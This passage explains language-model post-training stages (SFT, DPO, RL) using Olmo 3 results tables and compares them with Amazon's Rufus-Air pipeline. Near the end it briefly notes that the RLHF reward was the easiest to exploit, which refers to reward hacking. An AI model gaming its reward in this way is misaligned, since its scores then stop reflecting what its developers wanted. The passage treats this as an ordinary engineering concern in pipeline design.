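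Zhao and colleagues describe this division of labour more generally. Training on outside answers can introduce behaviour that a model does not yet produce reliably, while training on the model's own answers corrects the mistakes it makes in practice, including those that follow from its earlier steps. Neither kind of data does both well, which is one reason to use them in sequence.

The stages also improve different abilities. The next table follows four Olmo 3 models through the pipeline.

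| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SFT | DPO | RL | AIME 2025: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in all four models during DPO and fell in three of them during RL. AIME scores rose in both stages, and RL added 12 and 35 points on the two Instruct models. Because RL started from the DPO-trained models, these results don't compare the two methods directly, but they show that RL can undo gains from DPO. When the team ran RL for longer on the 32-billion-parameter Think model, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 69.1%, the same as before DPO.

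DPO can also make the RL stage easier to run. For the Instruct models, the team removed chat pairs in which one answer was more than 100 tokens longer than the other. This shortened the DPO model's answers and lowered its maths scores, but the model trained more steadily during RL and performed better afterwards. The team suspects that a concise model could make better use of the 7-billion-parameter RL run's limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

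Online RL is slow, which gives developers another reason to run DPO first. In a typical Olmo RL run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which only 125 were spent on training. Any improvement the model gets from DPO's stored pairs is one it doesn't need to get from the slower online stage.

A pipeline can also skip DPO. For Amazon's Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues followed SFT with six stages of RL for reasoning, coding, instruction following and agentic tasks, and then a final stage of RLHF. Their SFT stage used nine million examples, many of them written by other models. They credit it with building the broad abilities that RL later refined, so SFT did much of the preparation that Ai2 split between SFT and DPO.

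Ai2 ran DPO before RL and then lost some of the gain in chat quality. Chang's group instead ran RLHF last, because its reward was the easiest to exploit. That stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, though the official chat version of the same base model scored 60.3%.
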